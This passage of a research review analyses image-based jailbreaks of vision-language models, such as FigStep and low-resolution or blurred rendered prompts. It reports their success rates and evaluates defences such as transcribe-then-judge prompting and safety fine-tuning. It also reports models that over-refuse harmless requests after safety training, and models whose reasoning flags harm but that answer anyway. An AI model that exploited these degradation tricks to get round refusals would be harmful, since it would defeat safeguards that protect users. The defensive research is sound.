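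The scoring could also count some misreadings as unsafe replies. Three language models judged each reply, and a person settled the 4.1% of cases where they disagreed. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave harmful information or showed a compliant attitude towards an obviously harmful request. The role-play asks the model to begin with a sentence of agreement, so a model could write that sentence, misunderstand the rest and still be marked unsafe. This could explain part of the rise from zero to 42.9%, but probably not all of it.

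### Where the model notices the harm

To find out why refusals failed, the researchers used *probes*, their simple classifiers trained on the model's activations for harmful and harmless typed texts. At each layer $l$, they took the vector $h^{(l)}$ at the last token and trained a logistic regression,

$$p^{(l)} = \sigma\bigl(W^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $p^{(l)}$ is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. They trained on 80% of the texts and kept the rest for testing. Then they froze the probes and applied them to pictures of harmful text.

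The probes detected harm in the early layers when the pictures were sharp. When picture quality was in the dangerous range, the early layers looked much as they did for harmless text, and a clear sign of harm appeared only in deeper layers. The researchers propose that the early layers use up their capacity deciphering the letters, so harm becomes apparent only after the layers that trigger a refusal. They call this *cognitive overload*.

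The delay doesn't establish that explanation. Any hard-to-read text should take more layers to decode, harmful or not, and the probe results don't show that late recognition causes the harmful answer. A direct test would be to move the missing signal back into the early layers and check whether refusals return. It is also unclear which vector the probes used. The paper defines it as the one at the last token of the model's response, which would reflect the answer as well as the request.

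Another experiment ruled out the total number of image vectors as the problem. A low-resolution picture is smaller, so the model receives fewer vectors and does less computation. The researchers added blank space around the degraded pictures until they were as large as the sharp ones, but Doubao still answered 42.1% and Qwen3-VL 69.4%. The number of vectors for each letter could still matter, because blank space doesn't increase it.

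Asking the models to transcribe and assess the text before answering removed most of the effect. They may have been able to read the requests without connecting the words with a refusal in time. A simpler possible explanation is that the extra instruction prompted them to check for harm.

### Why the two studies disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies, with opposite results. In the Cisco experiments, smaller text and heavier blur made it answer fewer harmful prompts. In the other study, lower resolution made it answer many more. (That study tested blur only on Doubao and Qwen3-VL, so for Claude the contrast is between blur or small letters and low resolution.)

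Legibility explains part of the disagreement. Both studies found very few harmful answers when the text was almost unreadable, and Claude's empty replies indicate that Cisco's heavily blurred text was in that category. It is harder to explain why Cisco found no rise in harmful answers before the fall. Claude's highest rate, 21.6% with 10-pixel text, is only about four points above its average for larger letters, and repeated runs of one condition differed by that much. In the other study, Claude did worst at a resolution where the letters were about as small as those in Cisco's smallest conditions, but in those Cisco conditions Claude's rate was between 1.2% and 10.5%.

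The choice of prompts is the most likely cause of the difference between the results. The 770 requests all used the same role-play, which Claude refused every time as typed text or as a sharp image, so the attack's success rate could only rise. Cisco's mixture of jailbreaks worked on 47% of typed attempts and about 18% of clear images, so its success rate could also fall. Degrading the images could make some requests unreadable and weaken the model's refusal of others. Which effect is larger would then depend on how often the model refused before the images were degraded.

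The studies also differed in other ways. The Cisco researchers placed the text on a large white square, while the others cropped each picture tightly around the words. An AI service that resizes images could treat these differently. The typed instructions told the model to follow the text in one study and to answer the question in the other. Cisco turned off the provider's extra safety filters, but that should have made harmful answers more common, so it can't explain Cisco's lower rates. Both judges were lenient in counting attacks as successful, one by accepting any useful fact and the other by accepting a compliant attitude.

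Blur should also be measured relative to letter height. By that measure, Cisco's moderate blur was milder than any the other researchers used, so it may have been too weak to produce the effect. Its heavy blur fell within the range they tested, but Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate dropped there, while that of the other study's version of Qwen3-VL rose to 64.9%. Blur may make text unreadable to a small model sooner than to a larger one.

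One experiment could settle most of this by sending both sets of prompts to the same version of Claude, in both layouts, with image quality falling in small steps from sharp to illegible. The same judges would classify every reply as a harmful answer, refusal, misreading or empty reply, and a separate conversation would test whether the model could transcribe each image. Harmless versions of the prompts would go through the same steps. If both sets of prompts produced the most harmful answers at intermediate quality, image quality would be the cause. If only the role-play prompts did, the weakness would be specific to that combination of wording and image. If the peak disappeared when misread images were excluded, that would suggest the scoring had produced it.

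In any of these cases, the training set should include degraded images of text, both harmful and harmless, up to the point where the model can no longer read them. A set with only large, crisp letters leaves out the conditions in which Claude and GPT-4.1 did worst.

### Other scripts

An attack that shows text in an unfamiliar script can fail because the model can't read it, as with a badly blurred image. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) translated MM-SafetyBench into 11 languages besides English, with native or proficient speakers choosing the final translations. In one test, they typed the harmful request in each language and paired it with a black image. In another, they typed the instructions but put the harmful phrase in the image, written in the language's own script. An AI judge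 labelled the replies.

The comparison covered three open models. PALO and PARROT follow LLaVA's design and learned most of their languages from a late round of training on translated instructions about images. Qwen3-VL was built on a strongly multilingual language model and trained on multilingual image data at several stages.

With the phrase drawn in English, up to 35% of PALO's replies and 39% of PARROT's were unsafe. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu script, PALO's unsafe rate was between 0% and 4%, but its refusal rate was also close to zero. Few replies were unsafe because PALO had usually failed to read the phrase, and described an imaginary scene or wrote something incoherent. Malik and colleagues call this *safety-by-failure*.

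When the requests were typed, PALO's unsafe rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it again refused few of them. PALO and PARROT reached 24% to 33% in languages they handled well. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with its lowest unsafe rate in English (3%) and its highest in Bengali (16%). A model that gets better at Bengali can also answer more harmful requests in it, so better language training can raise the unsafe rate unless refusals improve as well.

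For drawn phrases, Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate was between 5% and 16%, and its refusal rate was between 4% and 21%. Even the highest of each rate adds up to only 37%, so most replies were neither unsafe nor refusals. Malik and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as genuine safety across languages on the grounds that the model actively refuses. Some of the remaining replies were probably sensible, harmless answers, since MM-SafetyBench includes topics such as legal and financial advice. Others could be misreadings, and without a transcription test there is no way to tell how many.

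This experiment also rendered only key phrases as images, following MM-SafetyBench, so it doesn't measure refusals of whole requests in different scripts. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* rendered complete prompts in Chinese. When the images were sharp, Doubao answered 16.7% of the prompts, GPT-4.1 18.0% and Qwen3-VL 18.3%. At the worst resolution, these rates rose by 53.6, 21.0 and 26.7 points respectively, so the effect of poor image quality isn't limited to the Latin alphabet.

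When the pictures were sharp, GPT-4.1 answered only 2.1% of the English requests but 18.0% of the Chinese ones. Doubao also answered more often in Chinese, while Qwen3-VL answered less often, at 18.3% in Chinese and 35.1% in English. If the Chinese prompts matched the English ones in content and difficulty, two of the three models were worse at refusing a clearly printed request because it was in Chinese. Testing the same Chinese prompts as typed text would show whether the script in the picture caused this or whether those two models refuse less often in Chinese in either format.

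## Training the model to transcribe the text before judging the request

A model that can transcribe a request shown as an image can turn it back into text, the form in which its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. The model first writes out the text in the image, then judges the transcript as if the user had typed it, and then answers. Given a picture of the question about faking a doctor's note, it would write down the question, recognise that it asks for help with a forgery, and decline.

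Researchers have tested this procedure mostly by prompting models to follow it. Related training methods teach a model to describe the image or reason about its risks, but none teaches it to copy the text word for word.

### Prompting a model to copy the text first

The researchers behind *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* send the image with a typed instruction that has three steps:

1. Transcribe the text exactly, including any typos or distortions.
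2. Assess whether the transcript contains harmful, illegal or unethical instructions, and whether its final question is harmful.
3. Refuse if the text or the question is harmful.

Tests of transcribing the text before judging the request mainly used degraded images, which can weaken refusals even when the model can still read the words. At the worst resolution for Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 67.4% to 4%. On sharp images with awkward lettering, Doubao's rate fell from 3.8% to 1.0%.

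The procedure also seemed to help with ordinary reading. On 300 harmless questions about documents, none of the three models tested refused anything, and all three gave better answers. Qwen3-VL's score for matching the reference answers rose from 0.39 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero refusals in 300 puts the true refusal rate below about 1% for documents of this kind. But few ordinary documents sound alarming, so this is weak evidence about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The main drawback was that the average output roughly doubled in length.

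The researchers describe the procedure with a formula. If $I$ is the image, $T$ the transcript, $S$ the safety verdict and $R$ the response, they write

$$P(R, S, T \mid I) = P(T \mid I)\, P(S \mid T)\, P(R \mid S, T).$$

In this formula, the verdict depends on the transcript alone. But the model produces all three parts in one reply with the image in its context, so the last two terms should be $P(S \mid T, I)$ and $P(R \mid S, T, I)$. The model can still judge or answer from the image, whatever it wrote in the transcript. The original formula would hold only if a developer ran the second and third steps separately, without the image.

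It is also unclear how much transcribing the text contributes, because the researchers don't report a version that asks for the safety check without the transcript. Prompts of this kind have worked less well on other models. When Gong and colleagues warned three models from 2023 to check the text in an image, FigStep still had success rates of 92%, 80% and 64%. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety instructions on 100 FigStep images, including one that told the model to transcribe the text, state the full request and decide whether it could cause harm. Even with the best of the five, the attack had a success rate of 22.9% on R1-OneVision and 25.2% on LLaVA-CoT, two open models trained to reason before answering. The models in the three-step experiment were mostly much larger, and GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL followed the steps every time.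 That may explain the difference, but the attacks were different too.

### Answering with the image removed

An earlier defence removes the image before the final answer. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested five models on 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. Four of the five gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time, but without the pictures all five did so almost every time. LLaVA-1.5-7B also judged the safety of its own replies with more than 95% accuracy.

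Their method, ECSO, uses both findings. The model answers as usual and then checks its own reply. If it classifies the reply as harmful, it describes the parts of the image relevant to the user's question and answers again using the description instead of the image, with a reminder to be harmless and ethical. A request takes two calls to the model, or four if the first reply is flagged.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on eight MM-SafetyBench topics, with the key phrase shown as text in an image. ECSO raised the share of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.1% to 90.3%. (They print a starting average of 31.7%, but their figures for the eight topics average 48.1%, which also fits their stated gain of 42.2 points.) When the whole question was typed and there was no image, the share was 81.9%. They attribute ECSO's higher share to the reminder, so removing the image can't explain the whole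 gain.

*VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) later found much smaller effects when it tested ECSO on 150 of the benchmark's drawn-phrase images. On a scale where higher is safer, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score fell from 3.67 to 3.58, while Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 6.08 to 7.53. The paper's own method trains a separate model to reason about the image and the question and then add safety reminders to the typed text. It raised the scores to 7.68 and 8.98 without transcribing the image's text or removing the image.

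This approach assumes that a model refuses text more reliably than images, which isn't always true. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced benchmark images with captions written by a larger VLM. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 66.5% to 48.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose from 38.5% to 58.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision, whose rate on JailBreakV also rose from 5.7% to 44.3%. For a model like Llama 3.2 Vision, turning the image into text could remove protection it already has.

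### How misreading limits refusals

Let $t$ be the probability that the transcript keeps the request's harmful meaning, and $j$ the probability that the model refuses such a transcript. The share of harmful requests refused by this route is then

$$t \times j.$$

Suppose a model's transcripts keep the harmful meaning of a fraction $t = 0.95$ of the harmful requests shown in sharp images, and the model refuses 90% of those. It then refuses $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ of all the harmful requests. If blur lowers $t$ to 0.60, it refuses only 54%, although it judges the transcripts as well as before.

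The model may not give harmful answers to all of the other 46%. Out of 100 blurred requests, 60 transcripts keep the harmful meaning, and the model refuses 54 of those and answers 6. The other 40 transcripts lose the harmful meaning. If the model answers from the transcript alone, it will mostly answer a garbled or different question, and only about 6 answers may be harmful. If the image is still in its context, it may work out the real request while answering, and as many as 46 answers could be harmful.

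A model's average reading accuracy is a poor estimate of $t$, because the meaning may depend on a few words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed 89.2% of words correctly and Doubao 69.1% at the resolutions where they gave the most harmful answers. If a request depended on three words and the errors were independent, $t$ would be $0.892^3 \approx 0.71$ for Claude and $0.691^3 \approx 0.33$ for Doubao. These estimates are probably too low, since real errors tend to cluster and a model can often infer the meaning from the other words.

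When Gong and colleagues extracted the text from FigStep images and gave it to Llama 2, the model flagged only 40% of it as harmful. With $j = 0.4$, a model that transcribed every image perfectly would still refuse only 40% of the time. The judging step should therefore consider the user's typed instruction along with the transcript, because a heading over an empty list looks much more harmful when the user asks the model to fill it in.

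### Models that correct what they read

A transcript can also be wrong because the model corrects mistakes in the text. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) made 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. The altered characters were legible, so a faithful transcript would have kept every mistake.

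When a system misread a scrambled English word, it sometimes wrote the original word instead. Gemini 3 Flash and two traditional text-recognition tools made no errors of this kind, but they made up 27.4% of the errors by Qwen3.5-4B and 58.6% of those by olmOCR-2, a VLM specialised in reading documents. These percentages are shares of the errors, though Lee and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of all altered words. Qwen3.5-4B misread only 3.0% of the scrambled words, so it silently corrected about 0.8% of them, and olmOCR-2 silently corrected about 2.8%.

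Correcting a misspelt word may help with safety, since a user might have misspelt a harmful word to hide it. But the model might also replace a harmful word with a more familiar harmless one. Qwen3-VL-4B also misread unaltered words more often when other words on the page were scrambled. Its error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.4% on clean pages to 2.9% on pages with scrambled words. In a separate test, where it had to read one highlighted word, it sometimes gave a prominent word from elsewhere on the page.

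These rates are too low to change $t$ much for a short, clearly printed request. An instruction not to correct anything, like the one in the three-step prompt, reduced the extra errors by roughly 30% to 50% but raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Turning on the models' reasoning mode added little. The pages contained ordinary web text, so the experiment did not test whether a safety-trained model softens or leaves out harmful words when it copies them, which would damage this defence more.

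### Training a model to describe the image

The published methods do not go as far as training the model to transcribe the text verbatim, though the training data would be simple to make. Whoever renders a request as an image already has its exact text, so the target reply could be that text, followed by a verdict and an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning could then train all three parts together. The training set would still need harmless rendered requests alongside the harmful ones.

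*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in form to this approach. It trains a model to describe an image before answering, using reinforcement learning on SPA-VL's typed requests. The model writes eight replies to each request, each with a description and an answer. An automatic judge scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

One reward checks the format. Another scores the answer:

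$$R_{\text{answer}} = u \times 0.35^{h},$$

where $u$ is its usefulness and $h$ its harmfulness, both from 0 to 5. A harmless answer with a usefulness of 4 earns 4 points, while an equally useful answer with a harmfulness of 2 earns only 0.49. The third reward is for the description:

$$R_{\text{description}} = g \times c.$$

Here $c$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the description covers. To determine $g$, a separate text-only model answers the same question from the description alone. $g$ is 1 if both models identify a risk, or if neither does and neither gives unsafe advice. Otherwise it is 0. A description that leaves out the dangerous part of a picture will therefore often get no reward, because the text-only model won't detect the risk that the VLM identified.

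This rewards describing the image rather than transcribing its text. Visible text is one of six things that count towards $c$, and the judge isn't given the image, so it can't check the text for accuracy. A summary of a request shown as text could earn most of the points.

The answer reward can also favour extremely harmful answers over bare refusals. A refusal that doesn't engage with the request has a usefulness of 0 and earns nothing, but an extremely harmful and useful answer earns $5 \times 0.35^5 \approx 0.03$. Training rescales each reward within a group of eight replies, which magnifies this small difference when the group contains only these two kinds of reply. A refusal that gives a reason or offers safe help can earn more, so such groups may be rare.

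Ma and colleagues trained four small Qwen3.5 models. The table gives FigStep's attack success rate, and "Base" marks versions that had not yet been instruction-tuned.

| Model | Untrained, answers directly | Untrained, describes first | Trained, describes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 62.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 67.6% | 49.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.2% | 35.6% | 14.6% |
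| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 64.0% | 64.2% | 16.0% |

Asking for a description made almost no difference to the untrained 4B models, while training made a large difference. The smaller models didn't benefit. The increase in harmful replies from 2B-Base is misleading, though, because in 66 of the 81 cases where a reply changed from safe to harmful, the untrained model had just described an empty list instead of filling it in.

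The trained model seems to use its description. The published averages imply that attacks on the trained 4B-Base model succeeded about 46% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 16% when it described the image first. But the descriptions were not enough to restore refusals in a text-only model. Given the same descriptions and the original instruction, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful answers to 52.4% of the FigStep requests. Much of the gain must therefore come from what the VLM learned to do with its own descriptions.

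Ma and colleagues found refusal rates below 1% on two general benchmarks, but they didn't test harmless requests shown as images of text. On MSSBench, which pairs the same harmless-sounding question with safe and dangerous scenes, the 4B-Base model's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 49.3% after training. A model that answers everything would score about 50%.

### Training on written safety reasoning

Teaching a model to reason doesn't automatically make it safer. Lou and colleagues found that LLaVA-CoT answered 84.8% of FigStep requests, compared with 55.8% for the model it was trained from. Safety training of this kind therefore adds examples whose reasoning addresses the risk.

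Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's refusals to make VLGuard-R. A large VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, explained why each of about 2,000 harmful requests was unsafe and then gave a safe reply. The same VLM wrote the answers for their MIS set, which they combined with 500 general examples. Both methods use ordinary fine-tuning and teach reasoning about risk, but neither includes a step for transcribing text. The table shows the results for InternVL2.5-8B, including both halves of MSSBench.

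| Training | FigStep ASR | Dangerous situations handled safely | Harmless situations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| VLGuard-R | 0.6% | 35.4% | 88.3% |
| MIS | 0.6% | 40.0% | 87.7% |

With written reasoning, the model answered many more of the harmless questions than with VLGuard's original refusals, but it also missed more of the dangerous ones. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by $d'$, rose from 0.60 with VLGuard to 0.82 with VLGuard-R and about 0.9 with MIS. On Qwen2-VL-7B, $d'$ fell from 0.68 with VLGuard to 0.61 with VLGuard-R. The models therefore over-refused less mainly because they had a higher threshold for objecting, though better judgement also helped the first model.

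The reasoning in Lou and colleagues' training set, Think-in-Safety, comes from DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, so a VLM first describes each image from VLGuard or SPA-VL. DeepSeek-R1 then reasons about the description and the request. The description is used only to create the training data. The VLM being trained is given the original image and learns to produce the reasoning and the final answer.

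Yousaf and colleagues suspected that imitating another model's reasoning makes a VLM refuse too much. Their method, Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA), has the model write its own training examples in three calls. For each harmful request, the model first drafts its reasoning after a short safety warning. In the second call, it rewrites the draft to state what the user is asking and why it should decline. In the third, it writes a refusal based on the new reasoning and suggests a safe alternative. For harmless requests, the training set keeps the model's ordinary answers. The three calls are needed only to make the data, so the finished model reasons and answers in a single reply.

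Of these training methods, the closest to transcription has the model state what the user is asking, but the model can paraphrase. The training requests come from VLGuard and SPA-VL, so they very likely include no requests written entirely as text in an image.

Yousaf and colleagues used each method to train two models on the same 4,055 requests. They also wrote XSTest's harmless questions on white images and asked the models to extract the text and say whether the request was safe.

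| Model and training | FigStep ASR | MOSSBench, harmless refused | XSTest images, harmless judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, original | 81.2% | 16.3% | 25.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 5.2% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| SGSA | 2.0% | 54.3% | 34.6% |
| R1-OneVision, original | 69.8% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 0.2% | 56.0% | 48.4% |
| SGSA | 0.4% | 48.3% | 30.1% |

SGSA stops FigStep about as well as Think-in-Safety and leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests, but over-refusal is still severe. On MOSSBench, LLaVA-CoT refused more than three times as often after SGSA training as before. SGSA did worse than Think-in-Safety on pictures that contain something dangerous along with a sign forbidding it. On these, LLaVA-CoT refused 71.8% of the harmless requests after SGSA training, compared with 62.0% after Think-in-Safety training.

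The XSTest images are the most relevant control because they show harmless requests as text. They test the transcribe-and-judge steps directly, although a model might call a request unsafe and still answer it in conversation. They differ from FigStep's images in layout and task, and there is no matching result for harmful questions drawn the same way. So we can't combine the two columns into a reliable measure of how well the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

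The gains from SGSA also varied by test. On BeaverTails-V, a broader set of harmful image questions, LLaVA-CoT with SGSA still gave harmful answers 30.0% of the time, down from 61.8% without it.

### Reasoning that doesn't control the answer

Transcribing the text and judging the request correctly does not prevent harm if the model then answers anyway. Lou and colleagues tested five untrained reasoning models on FigStep, scoring their reasoning and final answers separately. Depending on the model, 29.4% to 46.6% of all replies combined safe reasoning with a harmful answer. Among replies with safe reasoning, about two-thirds to four-fifths ended in a harmful answer.

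This result supports only a limited conclusion, because reasoning counted as "safe" if it contained nothing harmful, even if it didn't recognise the danger. Reasoning only about how to format the list could qualify. Lou and colleagues show examples in which a model's reasoning identified the harm but recast the request as fictional or educational and carried on. They don't report how often this happened.

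SGSA's development gives more direct evidence that training has to cover both parts. When Yousaf and colleagues used a single call and guided only the reasoning in their training examples, LLaVA-CoT still answered 44.0% of FigStep requests after training. It answered 29.1% when they guided only the conclusion. It answered 61.5% when they put both kinds of guidance into one call, compared with 2.0% with the full three-call method. Something about the separate steps clearly matters, since the single-call version used almost the same instructions.

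If the model does not always act on a harmful verdict, the earlier formula needs a third factor. With $t = 0.95$, a 90% chance of a harmful verdict and an 80% chance of acting on it, the refusal rate falls from 85.5% to 68.4%. A developer could estimate this factor by changing the verdict partway through a reply and checking whether the answer changes with it. Replacing the transcript with a harmless one would show whether the model was answering from the transcript or from the image.

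Splitting the steps into separate calls would ensure that a "harmful" verdict blocks the answer, because ordinary code could stop the process at that point. This suits a company that runs its own model, though it makes answers slower. Like other corrections made at run time, it offers little protection for an open-weight model.

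## How commercial assistants changed from 2023 to 2026

A company that runs its own model can also screen images before the model answers. OpenAI described such a check when it released image input in 2023. Later tests suggest that commercial assistants have become better at refusing requests shown as images of text. But the tests differ too much to establish how far the attack success rate has fallen, or whether training or screening caused the improvement.

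### GPT-4V at its release

OpenAI announced GPT-4V in September 2023. Its safety report on the model, *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), describes two tests with screenshots of text. In the first, OpenAI converted a large set of known typed jailbreaks into screenshots to check whether images gave attackers a new way to jailbreak the model. In the second, it used screenshots of a dataset for testing refusals of typed text. GPT-4V and its refusal system together met OpenAI's internal target of refusing 100% of the screenshots in this second test.

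The 100% figure is for the model combined with safeguards outside it. One of these safeguards uses a text-recognition tool to extract any words from an uploaded image. OpenAI then computes a moderation score for those words, in addition to checking what the user typed.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4V on harmful requests that combined typed text with pictures. It started with typed requests, had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with pictures from the web. A picture of a knife, for example, might replace a violent verb. People then filtered out poor substitutions. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. Most of the sentence in these examples is still typed, which is almost the opposite of FigStep. The card mentions no training on pictures of whole requests and presents the scanner as a safeguard against them.

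Adding image input doesn't seem to have weakened GPT-4V's refusals of harmful typed requests. OpenAI found that it refused them as reliably as the underlying language model did, whereas LLaVA became more likely to answer harmful typed questions after its visual training.

The card also shows why a commercial assistant can't refuse all pictures of text. Be My Eyes, a service for blind people and those with low vision, had been testing GPT-4V since March 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. One tester praised being able to explore logos and the pages of books. OpenAI gives no refusal rate for harmless screenshots, so the perfect score on harmful ones doesn't show how often the model over-refuses.

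### FigStep on GPT-4V and GPT-4o

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4V around the end of 2023 and later tested its successor, GPT-4o. They used the same 50 questions as in their ablation.

| Model | Typed question answered | FigStep answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 18% (9 questions) | 34% (17 questions) |
| GPT-4o | 28% (14 questions) | 48% (24 questions) |

GPT-4V and GPT-4o answered far fewer of the questions sent as FigStep images than the open models of the time, which answered 82% to 92% of them. With only 50 questions, the increase from typed text to FigStep could be chance for either model alone, but the combined increase from 23 to 41 answers out of 100 is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o had higher rates than GPT-4V, but a difference of seven questions out of 50 could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was less safe.

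The percentages may make these answers look more alarming than they are, because 15 of the 50 questions ask for tailored legal, financial or medical advice (there are five questions on each of ten topics). GPT-4o answered 14 of the typed questions, and all 14 could have been requests for such advice. It answered 24 of the FigStep versions, so at least nine of those were on more serious topics, such as fraud or malware. At least two of the FigStep questions GPT-4V answered were also on these more serious topics.

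The number of tries also affects the success rate. Gong and colleagues sent each FigStep image to GPT-4V ten times, twice as often as in their main experiment, and counted a success if any reply broke the rules. The 17 successful questions could therefore mean that anywhere from 3.4% of the 500 replies were harmful, if each question worked once, to 34%, if each worked every time. It is unclear whether the typed questions also got ten tries each. If they got fewer, part of the increase comes from the extra tries.

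These results don't contradict OpenAI's 100% figure. OpenAI used screenshots of an existing refusal dataset, which very likely didn't include FigStep's list format. That format had made a large difference on LLaVA and CogVLM.

Gong and colleagues attribute the relatively low attack success rate on GPT-4V to its text scanner. Variants designed to get past text scanning did better on both models, which supports this explanation. But OpenAI's public moderation service had flagged only 30% of the text in FigStep images. If the scanner inside GPT-4V worked equally well, it would stop 30 out of 100 requests. Only 34 succeeded, even with ten tries each, so the model's own behaviour would account for the other 36 failures, more than the scanner stopped. OpenAI's internal scanner may have been stricter than the public service, though, in which case it would account for more of the failures.

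### Four assistants compared in 2025

A larger comparison found that typed requests were slightly more successful than those with images. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 363 pairs of harmful prompts, one typed and one with an image. They sent every prompt to four assistants, and 17 annotators rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

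| Assistant | Replies counted as harmful, all prompts |
|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B (Mistral) | 62% |
| Qwen VL Plus (Alibaba) | 39% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 11% |

Pixtral and Claude followed the overall pattern, but Qwen gave harmful replies more often when the prompt included an image. Van Doren and Ford had expected images to make attacks more successful.

Their result is weak evidence about rendered requests, because only 89 of the 363 image prompts put the harmful text in the picture. In 211 others, the user typed the harmful text and attached a harmless image. The remaining 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The published comparison pools all three kinds, so image prompts could have a lower overall success rate than typed prompts even if rendering the text raised the rate, because attaching harmless images could have lowered it.

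The pairs don't always contain the same information either. In one published example, the typed version names a celebrity, while the other shows the person's picture instead. A model that refuses to identify people from photographs will fail to answer the second version for a reason unrelated to the harmful part. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse these identification requests, and it refused more than 98% of them.

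Claude's low rate partly reflects how often it declined to engage. Van Doren and Ford used only harmful prompts, so declining was a good result, but their test could not reveal over-refusal of harmless ones. The ranking of the four assistants is still informative because they all received the same prompts and the differences are large.

### OpenAI's later image tests

In its 2025 reports, OpenAI uses a broader image test that it introduced with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online. The test combines text and images into requests that OpenAI's rules forbid and measures the share of replies that are not unsafe. In an addendum to its GPT-5 report, OpenAI gives results for two versions from August and October 2025. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party compilation, lists scores for older models. Its GPT-5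 column refers to the main model, which answers without extended reasoning.

| Type of request | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5, main model | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9% | 93.5% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 96.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Illicit activity | 94.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Attack planning | 95.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
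| Self-harm | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Erotic content | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The clearest improvement was for illicit activity, where the share of unsafe replies fell from 5.4% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5's main model. The share for attack planning fell by a similar amount. Other categories had little room for improvement or showed no steady trend. For example, o3 did worse than GPT-4o on hate.

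The six categories sort requests by type of harm, and each could include requests that combine text and images in different ways. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-5 refuses a request shown as text in an image as reliably as a typed one. OpenAI's 2023 report addressed this question more directly.

GPT-4o's scores also suggest that this test is much easier than FigStep. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 5.4% of the illicit requests in OpenAI's test but answered 48% of the FigStep questions. The professional-advice questions can't explain all of that difference, because even if GPT-4o answered all 15 of them, it must also have answered at least nine of the other 35 (26%).

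OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5 show how much a score depends on the questions. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 report that it designed the "production benchmarks" to be harder than its standard set, with long conversations in several languages. The table compares results for illicit requests. The production scores come from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.1 and appear to be for the same two versions of GPT-5.

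| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Production benchmark, non-violent | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Image input | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The October version was clearly better on the two harder tests, but its image score fell slightly. A test can't show much further progress once a model already scores 99% on it.

The measure also has limits. It counts a reply as "not unsafe" whether the model refuses the request, misreads the picture or talks about something else. Language models grade the replies and make mistakes. When OpenAI checked GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm images by hand, it found that the grader had wrongly marked some safe replies as unsafe. Otherwise, it described GPT-5.2's image results as generally on par with earlier models. OpenAI had said the same of GPT-5.1, except that the reasoning version had become worse at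 handling self-harm requests with images.

In 2026, OpenAI reported a broader improvement in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The requests came from real use and from people trying to break the model. These are the right two measures, but the comparison is general and can't be read as a result for pictures of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions, about its alignment tests, that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and the same is true of a 99% score on an image test.

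### Newer models and other attacks

Researchers have continued to use FigStep itself on open models. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models without any added defence.

| Open model | FigStep answered |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 11.5% |

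Among the three Qwen models, the larger ones answered fewer harmful requests. All three were tested under the same conditions, so this comparison is more reliable than one between studies.

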